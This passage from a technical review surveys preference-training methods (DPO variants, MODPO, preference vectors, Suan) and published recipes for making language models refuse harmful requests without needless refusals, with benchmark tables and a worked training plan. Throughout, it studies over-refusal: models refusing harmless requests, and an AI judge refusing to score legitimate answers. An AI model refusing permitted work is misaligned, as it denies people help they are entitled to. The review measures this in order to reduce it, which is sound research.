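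An average limit makes training easier and may reduce over-refusal, but the developer has to decide how much harm to tolerate. Kim and colleagues tested PeCAN, another method from this family, but not C-DPO itself. In PeCAN, a setting called λ controls the weight on safety. Lowering λ from 3.2 to 0.15 raised helpfulness from 0.6 to 5.4 on the scale above, but reduced the share of safe answers from 90.6% to 48.4%.

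### Adding safety as a margin

Multi-objective DPO (MODPO) gives each objective a weight. One objective, usually helpfulness, determines the winner of each pair, and scores for the other adjust the margin. In ordinary DPO, the margin stands for the difference in reward between two answers. With two objectives, the margin that training aims for is

$$w_{\text{help}}\,(\text{helpfulness gap})+w_{\text{safe}}\,(\text{safety gap}).$$

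Suppose the burglary instructions score 3 points higher than the refusal on helpfulness and 3 points lower on safety. With equal weights, the target is zero and the model learns no preference for either response. With weights of 0.01 on helpfulness and 0.99 on safety, the target is −2.94, which corresponds to a 95% preference for the refusal.

In *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?*, Saha, Halder and colleagues (2026) used those lopsided weights to train four small models of 1 to 2 billion parameters. They first removed the models' existing safety training by fine-tuning them on harmful answers. Then they ran a loop in which other models wrote new attack prompts, the model in training answered each one several times, and automatic judges scored the answers for helpfulness and safety. Each time the loop had collected about 1,000 pairs, they ran MODPO and continued with the updated model.

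After five to eight rounds, safety scores on attack prompts improved by an average of 41.2% over the starting models, while helpfulness scores on those prompts fell by 9.4%. Saha and colleagues also ran MODPO on about 70,000 pairs from a fixed dataset with human labels. Their own models were 17.1% safer on the attack prompts than the MODPO models and 6.75% less helpful, and used between a sixth and an eleventh of the data.

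Both sets of models used MODPO, so the result is little evidence that MODPO is better or worse than DPO. It is stronger evidence for collecting pairs where the current model fails. Saha and colleagues also warn that the gains depend on how the automatic judges rate safety, and that a model with its safety training intact might respond differently.

### Combining models after training

Liang and colleagues avoid putting both objectives into one training run. Starting from the same SFT model, they use DPO to train one model to be more helpful and another to be less helpful, by reversing the labels. They do the same for harmlessness, which means deliberately training a harmful model. Subtracting the weights of each opposing pair of models gives two preference vectors:

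$$\phi_{\text{help}}=\theta_{\text{help}+}-\theta_{\text{help}-},\qquad \phi_{\text{safe}}=\theta_{\text{safe}+}-\theta_{\text{safe}-}.$$

The finished model is the SFT model plus a chosen amount of each:

$$\theta=\theta_{\text{SFT}}+\eta_{\text{help}}\,\phi_{\text{help}}+\eta_{\text{safe}}\,\phi_{\text{safe}}.$$

The burglary pair appears in both datasets, with the instructions preferred in one and the refusal in the other. No single run has to fit both labels, and the strengths $\eta$ determine which label has more influence. Changing the strengths takes seconds and requires no retraining.

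The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B with both strengths set to 1. GPT-4o scored helpfulness and harmlessness from 1 to 10, and the refusal rate is the share of ordinary factual questions that the model refused to answer.

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Refusals | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 5.9 | 8.4 | 21.2% | 19 hours |
| Safety-first rule | 5.6 | 6.5 | 6.7% | 1 hour |
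| BFPO, rewritten as DPO | 5.4 | 5.9 | 6.5% | 1 hour |
| Preference vectors | 6.1 | 8.0 | 10.1% | 4 hours |

Preference vectors came close to Safe RLHF on harmlessness with about half the refusals. Training models on reversed labels seems worthwhile, because without them the score from a separate harmlessness model fell from 3.25 to 1.27.

BFPO did much worse in Liang and colleagues' table than in its own paper. They had rewritten it with a DPO-style loss, which removed the squared loss that seemed so important in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, so the table is a weak test of BFPO as published.

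Combining vectors does not eliminate the conflict. When Liang and colleagues added two more vectors, for honesty and supportive counselling, to a 3-billion-parameter model, its harmlessness score dropped from 3.59 to 2.67. A negative $\eta_{\text{safe}}$ also makes the model more harmful, so a developer who lets users adjust the strengths would need to restrict their range.

### Suan's objections

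Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, object to the theory behind DPO and SafeDPO as well as to the models they produce. They argue that individual updates matter more than the optimum described in the proofs, because training rarely reaches it. They also argue that DPO's substitute for the KL penalty does not keep the model close to the reference model, and that this allows likelihood displacement. Finally, they object that some of the theory assumes the reference model wrote the answers, which is often untrue.

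Their alternative, Suan, starts from the updates they want. Its loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)+\tau\big)+\beta\sum_{y\in\{y_w,\,y_l\}}\log\cosh\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta(y)\Big).$$

The first term compares the two answers' current probabilities, without the reference model, and its effect on training weakens once the chosen answer is more probable. SafeDPO subtracts a margin so that the effect stays strong for longer, whereas Suan adds one (τ is 1) so that it weakens sooner. The second term is zero when neither answer's probability has changed and grows as either probability rises or falls.

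Cherednichenko and Klypa trained eight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on PKU-SafeRLHF. These are averages of the reported results across the eight models.

| Method | HarmBench attack success | OR-Bench harmless prompts refused | AlpacaEval quality (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 39.6% | 1.9% | 4.3 |
| DPO | 4.8% | 31.7% | 3.9 |
| IPO | 26.3% | 4.0% | 4.3 |
| SafeDPO | 5.1% | 20.6% | 3.2 |
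| Suan | 11.6% | 4.0% | 4.4 |

The over-refusal objection is well supported and agrees with what Kim and colleagues found on XSTest. But Suan is not safer, since its attack success rate across four sets of harmful prompts and eight models was higher than SafeDPO's in all 32 cases and higher than DPO's in 31. Some of the other methods' low rates are weak evidence of safety, because the models' answers had become too poor to do much harm. Cherednichenko and Klypa still describe the overall result as superior safety alignment, which holds only if one gives a lot of weight to avoiding needless refusals.

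The training settings may also have disadvantaged SafeDPO. Cherednichenko and Klypa trained a small set of added weights on compressed models for one pass, with a peak learning rate 200 times that of Kim and colleagues. Small sets of added weights usually need a higher rate, but a difference this large could explain some of the loss in quality. Cherednichenko and Klypa also chose τ using AlpacaEval and two of their other tests, but not HarmBench or OR-Bench.

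Suan's loss may handle the burglary pair badly because long answers have much lower log probabilities than short ones. Suppose the refusal has 20 tokens, the instructions have 300, and every token has a probability of 0.6 except the first word of the refusal, which has a probability of 0.001. The log probability is then about −17 for the refusal and −153 for the instructions. Because the refusal's is already much higher, the first term of Suan's loss gives the pair almost no weight, even though the model would almost never start to refuse. DPO and SafeDPO avoid this problem because they compare how much each answer's log probability has changed since training began. The problem also wouldn't arise for pairs of similar length.

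IPO's results are also puzzling, because it was far safer than DPO in Zhang and colleagues' experiment but far less safe than DPO in Cherednichenko and Klypa's. This may be because IPO changed the model less in both cases. Zhang and colleagues had included safety data in SFT, so a model that stayed close to its starting point kept some safe behaviour. Cherednichenko and Klypa started from models that carried out about 40% of HarmBench's requests, so a model that stayed close to that starting point would have remained unsafe.

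### The labels each method needs

| Method | Preference labels | Safety information | Main setting to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-first rule | More helpful answer, safer answer | Safety label for each answer | None beyond DPO's |
| BFPO | More helpful answer | Safety label for each answer | α and τ |
| SafeDPO | More helpful answer | Safety label for each answer | Δ |
| C-DPO | More helpful answer | Cost for each answer | Limit on average cost |
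| MODPO | More helpful answer | Safety score for each answer | Weights |
| Preference vectors | More helpful answer, safer answer | None beyond the preference | Strengths of the vectors |
| Suan | One winner per pair | None beyond the winner | τ and β |

Safety labels are often easier to collect than a second set of comparisons because a classifier can label existing answers. But no method in the table adds information about harms missing from the data, such as insurance fraud when every safety pair concerns burglary.

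Labelling a dangerous answer as safe can be worse than leaving the prompt out of the data. In the example of the charcoal grill in a tent, a labeller who doesn't recognise the risk of carbon monoxide will mark both answers as safe. If the rater also prefers the answer that explains how to bank the coals, the safety-first rule, BFPO and SafeDPO all train the model to give that answer.

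## Setting up and checking a training run

Most published recipes run SFT before DPO and include safety data in both. They differ widely in how much safety data they use and who writes the responses. Few come with experiments that vary one choice at a time, so developers have to plan some parts of a run with very little evidence.

### Published recipes

Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 describes using safety examples in both stages. The preference pairs covered adversarial and borderline prompts, and Meta found that safety pairs were particularly effective when the two responses were very different. Meta also adjusted the mix of adversarial, borderline and helpfulness examples to the size of the model, but did not publish the proportions.

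The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) included safety datasets in the SFT stage of Tülu 3 in 2024 and reused some SFT prompts for preference pairs. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the data mix of Ai2's later Olmo 3 models. In that mix, 10,957 of about 2.1 million SFT examples and 2,203 of about 150,000 DPO preference pairs come from CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that a model shouldn't simply carry out.

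That was apparently not enough to protect the model during DPO. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) found several examples in Olmo 3's training data that teach compliance with unsafe requests, and reports that results on HarmBench and XSTest got worse during DPO. *How I Aligned Your Model* also found that attacks succeeded more often after later training. On harmful requests translated into 43 languages, the attack success rate for Olmo 3 7B rose from 5.6% after Ai2's SFT to 15.1% in the finished model. Over-refusal fell from 12.0% to 3.1%. Reinforcement learning also took place between those two measurements, so DPO may not be responsible for the whole change.

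Microsoft repeated the process several times for its Phi-3 models. Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training*, call this a "break-fix" cycle. Each round involved preparing data, running DPO, testing the model on benchmarks, and having a red team look for weaknesses. They report that the cycle significantly reduced harmful content. Since each round changed the data as well as the model, nobody can say which part of the cycle contributed most to the reduction.

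*How I Aligned Your Model* gives the most recent open recipe, from October 2026. The recipe uses a multilingual dataset called MSafeTemp and documents nearly every setting.

| Recipe | Where the safety data goes | Notable choice |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (2024) | SFT and DPO | Dissimilar responses in safety pairs |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | SFT, with some prompts reused in DPO | Named safety datasets in SFT |
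| Phi-3 (2024) | DPO, over several rounds | Red teaming between rounds |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | SFT and DPO | Reinforcement learning afterwards |
| MSafeTemp (2026) | SFT and DPO | Ten times as many harmless pairs as harmful ones |

### Refusals in SFT before DPO

The MSafeTemp paper reports test results after each training stage, which show what SFT and DPO each contributed. The table covers four chat models that already had some safety training. It gives attack success rates on translated HarmBench requests, and refusals of harmless requests made by replacing the dangerous words in the same sentences.

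| Model | Measure | Original | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | Attack success | 10.3% | 3.0% | 1.4% |
| | Harmless requests refused | 10.3% | 13.4% | 6.3% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | Attack success | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| | Harmless requests refused | 23.2% | 13.5% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Attack success | 15.9% | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| | Harmless requests refused | 4.5% | 14.1% | 5.3% |
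| Olmo 3 7B | Attack success | 21.5% | 4.3% | 2.9% |
| | Harmless requests refused | 2.7% | 28.4% | 19.8% |

In three of the four models, SFT produced most of the drop in attack success but increased refusals of harmless requests. The fourth, Apertus 1.5, was already hard to attack but refused many harmless requests. SFT cut those refusals but slightly raised attack success. DPO then reduced refusals of harmless requests in all four models, though Olmo still refused far more of them than it had originally. SFT also weakened performance in mathematics. Llama's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, fell from 84.0% to 67.9%, and DPO then raised it by less than a point.

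*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) reports a similar difference between the effects of SFT and DPO in Hausa. SFT made refusals more fluent, and DPO cut false refusals to 11% while the model still refused every harmful test prompt.

SFT on refusals isn't always necessary. In *Alignment with Preference Optimization Is All You Need for LLM Safety*, Alami, Almansoori and colleagues (2025) ran DPO on Falcon 11B, a 2024 chat model, using 47,077 safety pairs and no safety SFT stage. The share of safe answers on a large set of risky prompts rose from 64.4% to 99.3%. Falcon already answered safely most of the time, whereas DPO had no effect on Manacá, which hardly ever refused. Alami and colleagues didn't test over-refusal, so the 99.3% could include many unnecessary refusals.

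### How much safety, borderline and general data

Training on refusals alone quickly makes a model refuse harmless prompts. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) ran SFT on five models that can handle Arabic, using only refusals as training data. Within ten training steps, or 320 examples, three models were refusing at least 96% of harmless prompts. The other two passed 80% by step 30.

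Mixing in helpful answers prevents this, but the right proportion depends on the model. For four of the five models, the best mix that Zbib and colleagues tried was 95% helpful answers and 5% refusals. The fifth, Fanar, needed 20% refusals to reach about the same refusal rate on harmful prompts.

*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* reports the most systematic scan of the mix. The researchers had earlier increased the number of refusals without adding general instructions, and the model refused half of the harmless test requests. In response, they trained a new model for each mix, keeping the same refusals and 280 helpful answers and varying only the amount of general data.

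| General data in the mix | Harmful requests refused (of 16) | Harmless requests refused (of 34) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 (100%) | 11 (32.4%) |
| 40% | 15 (93.8%) | 3 (8.8%) |
| 50% | 14 (87.5%) | 2 (5.9%) |
| 60% | 15 (93.8%) | 4 (11.8%) |

The fall in over-refusal from 32.4% to 5.9% is probably real. The rise at 60% is only two prompts, and with one training run for each mix it could easily be chance. Adding general data also made training longer, so the proportion wasn't the only thing that changed. The researchers recommend 40%, but describe the scan as exploratory.

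General data limits refusals of harmless requests and also helps the model follow instructions. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, 73.5% of the SFT signal came from general instructions, 16% from harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, and 10.5% from refusals. Without the general instructions, Apertus refused 38.7% of a set of harmless cybersecurity requests, compared with 4.6% with the full mix. DPO brought both refusal rates below 3%, but even after DPO, the model trained without general instructions scored only 39.2 on an instruction-following test, compared with 66.9 with the full mix.

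They also noticed that almost all of the short, one-sentence requests in their data were harmful, so a model could have learned to refuse a request because it was brief. They added about 25,000 short harmless requests to prevent this.

No comparable study tests a range of safety-data proportions for DPO. In MSafeTemp's recipe, 5,088 of Apertus's 58,272 pairs (about 9%) have harmful prompts. Zbib and colleagues used equal numbers of harmful and harmless pairs, and Alami's team used only safety pairs. These studies differ in so many other ways that comparing their results gives little evidence about the best proportion.

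A developer with limited time should probably use it to check comparison pairs rather than collect more. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO and measured how often an attack designed to suppress refusals succeeded. The attack succeeded 24.0% of the time after training on 1,000 high-quality pairs and 25.0% after training on 5,000 unselected ones. With Llama 3.1 8B, training on 5,406 filtered pairs also worked better than training on the larger original set.

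### Who writes the responses

Earlier experiments showed that on-policy pairs generally work better, and that seems to apply to refusals too. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Index SLM Technical Report*, compared two sets of chosen responses for a 1.9-billion-parameter chat model from the Chinese video company Bilibili. People wrote one set of refusals, and the model wrote the other when a system instruction told it to refuse. Training on the human refusals made the model refuse too much and forget other abilities, so the team used the model's own. Li and colleagues give no figures, but their explanation is plausible: the model gave the human refusals very low probability, so training towards them forced large changes.

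However, a safe model rarely writes the harmful answers that the pairs need. MSafeTemp's SFT data contained about 208,000 refusal examples, yet sampling several answers to each harmful prompt produced only those 5,088 pairs. The researchers accepted the smaller number rather than borrow harmful answers from another model. They kept a harmful prompt only if the model had both refused and complied, which avoids pairs of two refusals without using CHES scores.

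### β, the reference model and an added SFT term

The reference model should normally be the finished SFT model, including its refusal training. DPO's pull towards the reference is weak on prompts outside the comparison data, but a developer would still want that pull to favour safe behaviour.

Nearly everyone sets β to 0.1, including Llama 3, MSafeTemp, Index, Manacá and the Arabic study, and the last four don't report trying another value. Plaut's agents kept about as much of their safety training at 0.05 as at 0.1, which is reassuring but covers a narrow range. Learning rates vary much more. MSafeTemp used ten times the Arabic study's learning rate and made three passes through the data instead of one, so two runs with the same β can change a model by very different amounts.

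Llama 3 and MSafeTemp both add an SFT term for the chosen response, with a weight of 0.2. Neither reports what happened to refusals without it. The best evidence for the term is Razin and colleagues' experiment, where it stopped refusals from decreasing. Developers who copy the weight should check whether their software sums or averages the token log probabilities, because summing makes the term 200 times stronger for a 200-token response.

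### The order of stages

If Plaut's results on agents hold more generally, safety training has to come before or alongside helpfulness training. Starting even earlier may help. *Similar Models Learn Differently* compared two models that matched after SFT but had been trained on different data at the end of pretraining. After DPO on Chatbot Arena votes, the refusal rate fell by 9.1 percentage points for the model trained on ordinary web text and by 6.8 points for the one trained on safety data.

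The case for running DPO after a good SFT stage is less clear than the recipes suggest. Zbib and colleagues ran DPO on their best SFT models, using 10,000 pairs with harmful prompts, where a refusal was preferred to a harmful answer, and 10,000 with harmless prompts, where a helpful answer was preferred to a refusal. They tested the models on 1,254 harmful and 10,823 harmless Arabic prompts.

| Model | Harmful refused, SFT | Harmful refused, DPO | Harmless refused, SFT | Harmless refused, DPO |
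|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 92.3% | 88.1% | 16.5% | 16.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 92.8% | 86.1% | 22.6% | 17.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92.4% | 89.5% | 18.6% | 13.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 92.8% | 96.2% | 22.0% | 31.3% |

The same data made Llama refuse more prompts of every kind and the two Qwen models refuse fewer. ALLaM refused fewer harmful prompts, with almost no benefit in return. The fifth model, Fanar, has no directly measured result for this version of the data.

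In another version, the harmless pairs compared two helpful answers and contained no refusals. The results were similar, and no model's over-refusal differed by more than about three points. So the pairs meant to discourage needless refusals seem to have had very little effect, although similar pairs apparently worked well for MSafeTemp. MSafeTemp's models wrote their own answers, its harmless pairs greatly outnumbered the harmful ones, and it trained more intensively. Any of these could explain the difference.

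The Arabic study also shows the risk of relying on one run. Two Llama runs differed only in the order of the examples in the training file, which the software then reshuffled. One model refused 29.5% of harmless prompts and the other refused 74.8%, and nobody has established why.

### When to stop

There is little evidence on when to stop DPO to get the safest model. The Index and Arabic teams made one pass over their comparison data and the MSafeTemp team made three, but none of them reports how refusals changed during training.

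Results from SFT suggest how much the stopping point can matter. With 30% refusals in the training mix, ALLaM's over-refusal fell from 39.9% at step 50 to 19.5% at step 200, while it still refused over 92% of harmful prompts. Over the same steps, Qwen 2.5 7B's over-refusal rose from 26.1% to 39.8%, so the same stopping point would not have suited both models. It is safer to save the model regularly and test the saved versions, because the loss and the margin don't reliably show whether the model refuses.

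### Checking the result

The test needs free-form answers to harmful requests that were absent from training. Removing exact duplicates isn't enough, because a reworded or translated copy of a training prompt is hardly new. MSafeTemp therefore split the original requests first and kept every variation of a test request out of the training data.

The developer should also run the same tests on the SFT model, since the final model can score well but still lower than the SFT model did.

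Over-refusal is worth measuring on more than one set of prompts. On MSafeTemp's own harmless requests, DPO appeared to improve Olmo, with refusals falling from 28.4% to 19.8%. On OR-Bench, an outside set, refusals rose from 26.4% to 49.8%. The researchers' judge model classified about 20% of OR-Bench's supposedly harmless prompts as harmful, so the ideal refusal rate isn't zero, but that can't explain a rise of 23 points on the same prompts.

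Averages hide failures in particular areas. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, the 9.1-point loss was an average of 1.6 points on one set of harmful prompts, 10.2 on another and 15.5 on XSTest's unsafe prompts. Language can matter just as much. The larger Olmo 3.1 32B carried out none of HarmBench's requests in English but 13.7% of them in translation. The developer can use results broken down by kind of harm and by language to decide which comparison pairs to collect next.

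#### How many test prompts

A percentage from a small test can be badly misleading. If a model fails on a share $p$ of $n$ independent prompts, the 95% Wilson interval for its true failure rate is

$$\frac{p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96.$$

Manacá's result at 50% general data was 2 refusals of 34 harmless requests, which gives an interval of 1.6% to 19.1%. At 60%, there were 4 refusals, and the interval runs from 4.7% to 26.6%. Even with no failures in 200 prompts, the true failure rate could be as high as 1.9%.

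*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* reports a much narrower interval for the finished model's refusals of 218 harmful requests, from 94.1% to 98.7%.

The formula assumes the prompts are independent, but ten rewordings of one burglary request are not ten separate pieces of evidence. *How I Aligned Your Model* deals with this by repeatedly drawing random samples of the original requests, keeping all the variations of each together, and recalculating the result.

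Comparing the models before and after DPO prompt by prompt is better than checking whether the confidence intervals for their refusal rates overlap. If, out of 400 harmful requests, after DPO the model complies with 10 that it used to refuse and refuses 2 that it used to carry out, its refusal rate has dropped by only two points. But McNemar's test uses just the 12 prompts where the outcome changed. If DPO had no real effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time.

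#### Who judges the answers

Automatic judges can fail in ways that a final percentage doesn't show. The Manacá researchers used Claude to score answers to a set of general questions, six of which concerned safety. On two of the six, Claude refused to score any answer from any model, and the software averaged the other four. The researchers then checked their records and found the same problem in all eight of their earlier reports that used this test. Results need to include a judge's refusals as missing scores and give the number of answers judged.

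Simple keyword matching has the opposite problem, because it always gives an answer, even when it is wrong. It counted 6 of Manacá's 218 responses (2.8%) as non-refusals. When the researchers read those 6, they found 4 refusals in unexpected wording and only 1 case of harmful compliance, so the true rate of harmful compliance was about 0.5%.

People should read a random sample of responses as well as the apparent failures. Zbib and colleagues had two people label 300 responses without knowing which model wrote them. The two agreed on 89.0%, and the automatic judge matched the final human labels on 88.7%. For Arabic written in Latin letters, the judge matched the human labels on only 77.5%. In the same sample, 44 responses to harmful prompts weren't effective refusals, but only 25 were clearly harmful. The rest were confused, mixed or safe attempts to redirect the user.

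Rechecking responses with a second judge can show which conclusions depend on the choice of judge. The MSafeTemp paper rechecked 5,000 responses with judges from another model family. These judges were generally more lenient about partly harmful answers, but by their scores attack success still fell between the original model and the final one. The recheck also showed that most of the over-refusal added by SFT consisted of hedged or partial answers, not flat refusals.

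### A worked configuration

The following plan is an example for a hypothetical general assistant with 8 billion parameters. Nobody has tested this exact combination. The plan assumes the developer starts from a pretrained model and has a judge that can label individual answers as safe or unsafe.

| Choice | Setting | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| SFT data | 200,000 examples: 75% general, 15% harmless but risky-looking, 10% harmful | Close to MSafeTemp's proportions |
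| SFT length | One pass, learning rate 0.00001 | MSafeTemp and the Arabic study both used this |
| Harmful pairs | 3,000, each with a safe answer over an unsafe one | Pairs of two refusals can weaken refusing |
| Borderline pairs | 6,000, each with a useful answer over a needless refusal | Corrects over-refusal from SFT |
| General pairs | 21,000, all checked for safety | Keeps ordinary helpfulness in the training |
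| Authors of the responses | The SFT model | On-policy pairs have mostly worked better |
| Reference model | Frozen SFT model | It already refuses harmful requests |
| β | 0.1 | The usual value; little evidence for another |
| Added SFT term | Weight 0.2, averaged over tokens | Protects the chosen responses from losing probability |
| DPO length | One pass, learning rate 0.0000005 | A cautious start; raise it if behaviour doesn't change |
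| Repeats | Three runs with different random seeds | One run can go badly wrong by chance |

The 10/20/70 split between harmful, borderline and general pairs is the least certain choice in the table. It gives harmful requests a little more weight than MSafeTemp did and adds general pairs, which MSafeTemp left out of DPO. If the preferred answer in a general pair is unsafe, the developer follows SafeDPO's rule for swapping or dropping pairs.

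Finding 3,000 harmful pairs takes many more than 3,000 prompts. Suppose the SFT model refuses each harmful request 95% of the time, and the developer samples four answers per prompt. If the answers were independent, about 18.5% of prompts would produce both a refusal and a harmful answer, so 20,000 prompts would yield around 3,700 pairs. The real yield would be lower, because a model tends to refuse the same requests every time. The developer should include prompts from different kinds of harm, languages and phrasings, and write extra ones wherever the SFT model failed. Someone who knows the subject should check pairs about hidden dangers, such as the charcoal grill in the tent.

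With 128 pairs in each step, one pass takes about 234 steps. Before training starts, the developer decides how much harmful compliance they can accept. They then save the model every 25 steps, test each version on a development set, and pick the one with the lowest over-refusal that meets the limit. The results below are invented.

| Version | Harmful requests carried out | Harmless requests refused |
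|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 4.0% | 12% |
| DPO, step 100 | 1.8% | 7% |
| DPO, step 234 | 0.9% | 11% |

With a limit of 2%, the developer would choose step 100. With a limit of 1%, they would choose step 234 and accept more needless refusals.

The chosen version then goes through a final test that was not used in any of these decisions. The test might include 100 harmful requests for each of eight ordinary kinds of harm, 300 for each of two severe kinds, and 500 harmless requests that look risky. Even if the model has no failures on the 300 requests for a severe kind of harm, its true failure rate could still be about 1.3%. That may be too high for something like biological weapons, so the severe categories might need larger tests or a separate safeguard.

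If the model fails in one category, the developer adds pairs for that category and runs another round, much as Microsoft did with Phi-3. The developer uses new test prompts each time. If the margins grow but the answers stay the same, as happened with Manacá, more DPO on the same pairs probably isn't the best use of time, and the refusals probably need to go back into SFT. If DPO makes refusals worse without improving anything else, the developer should keep the SFT model.
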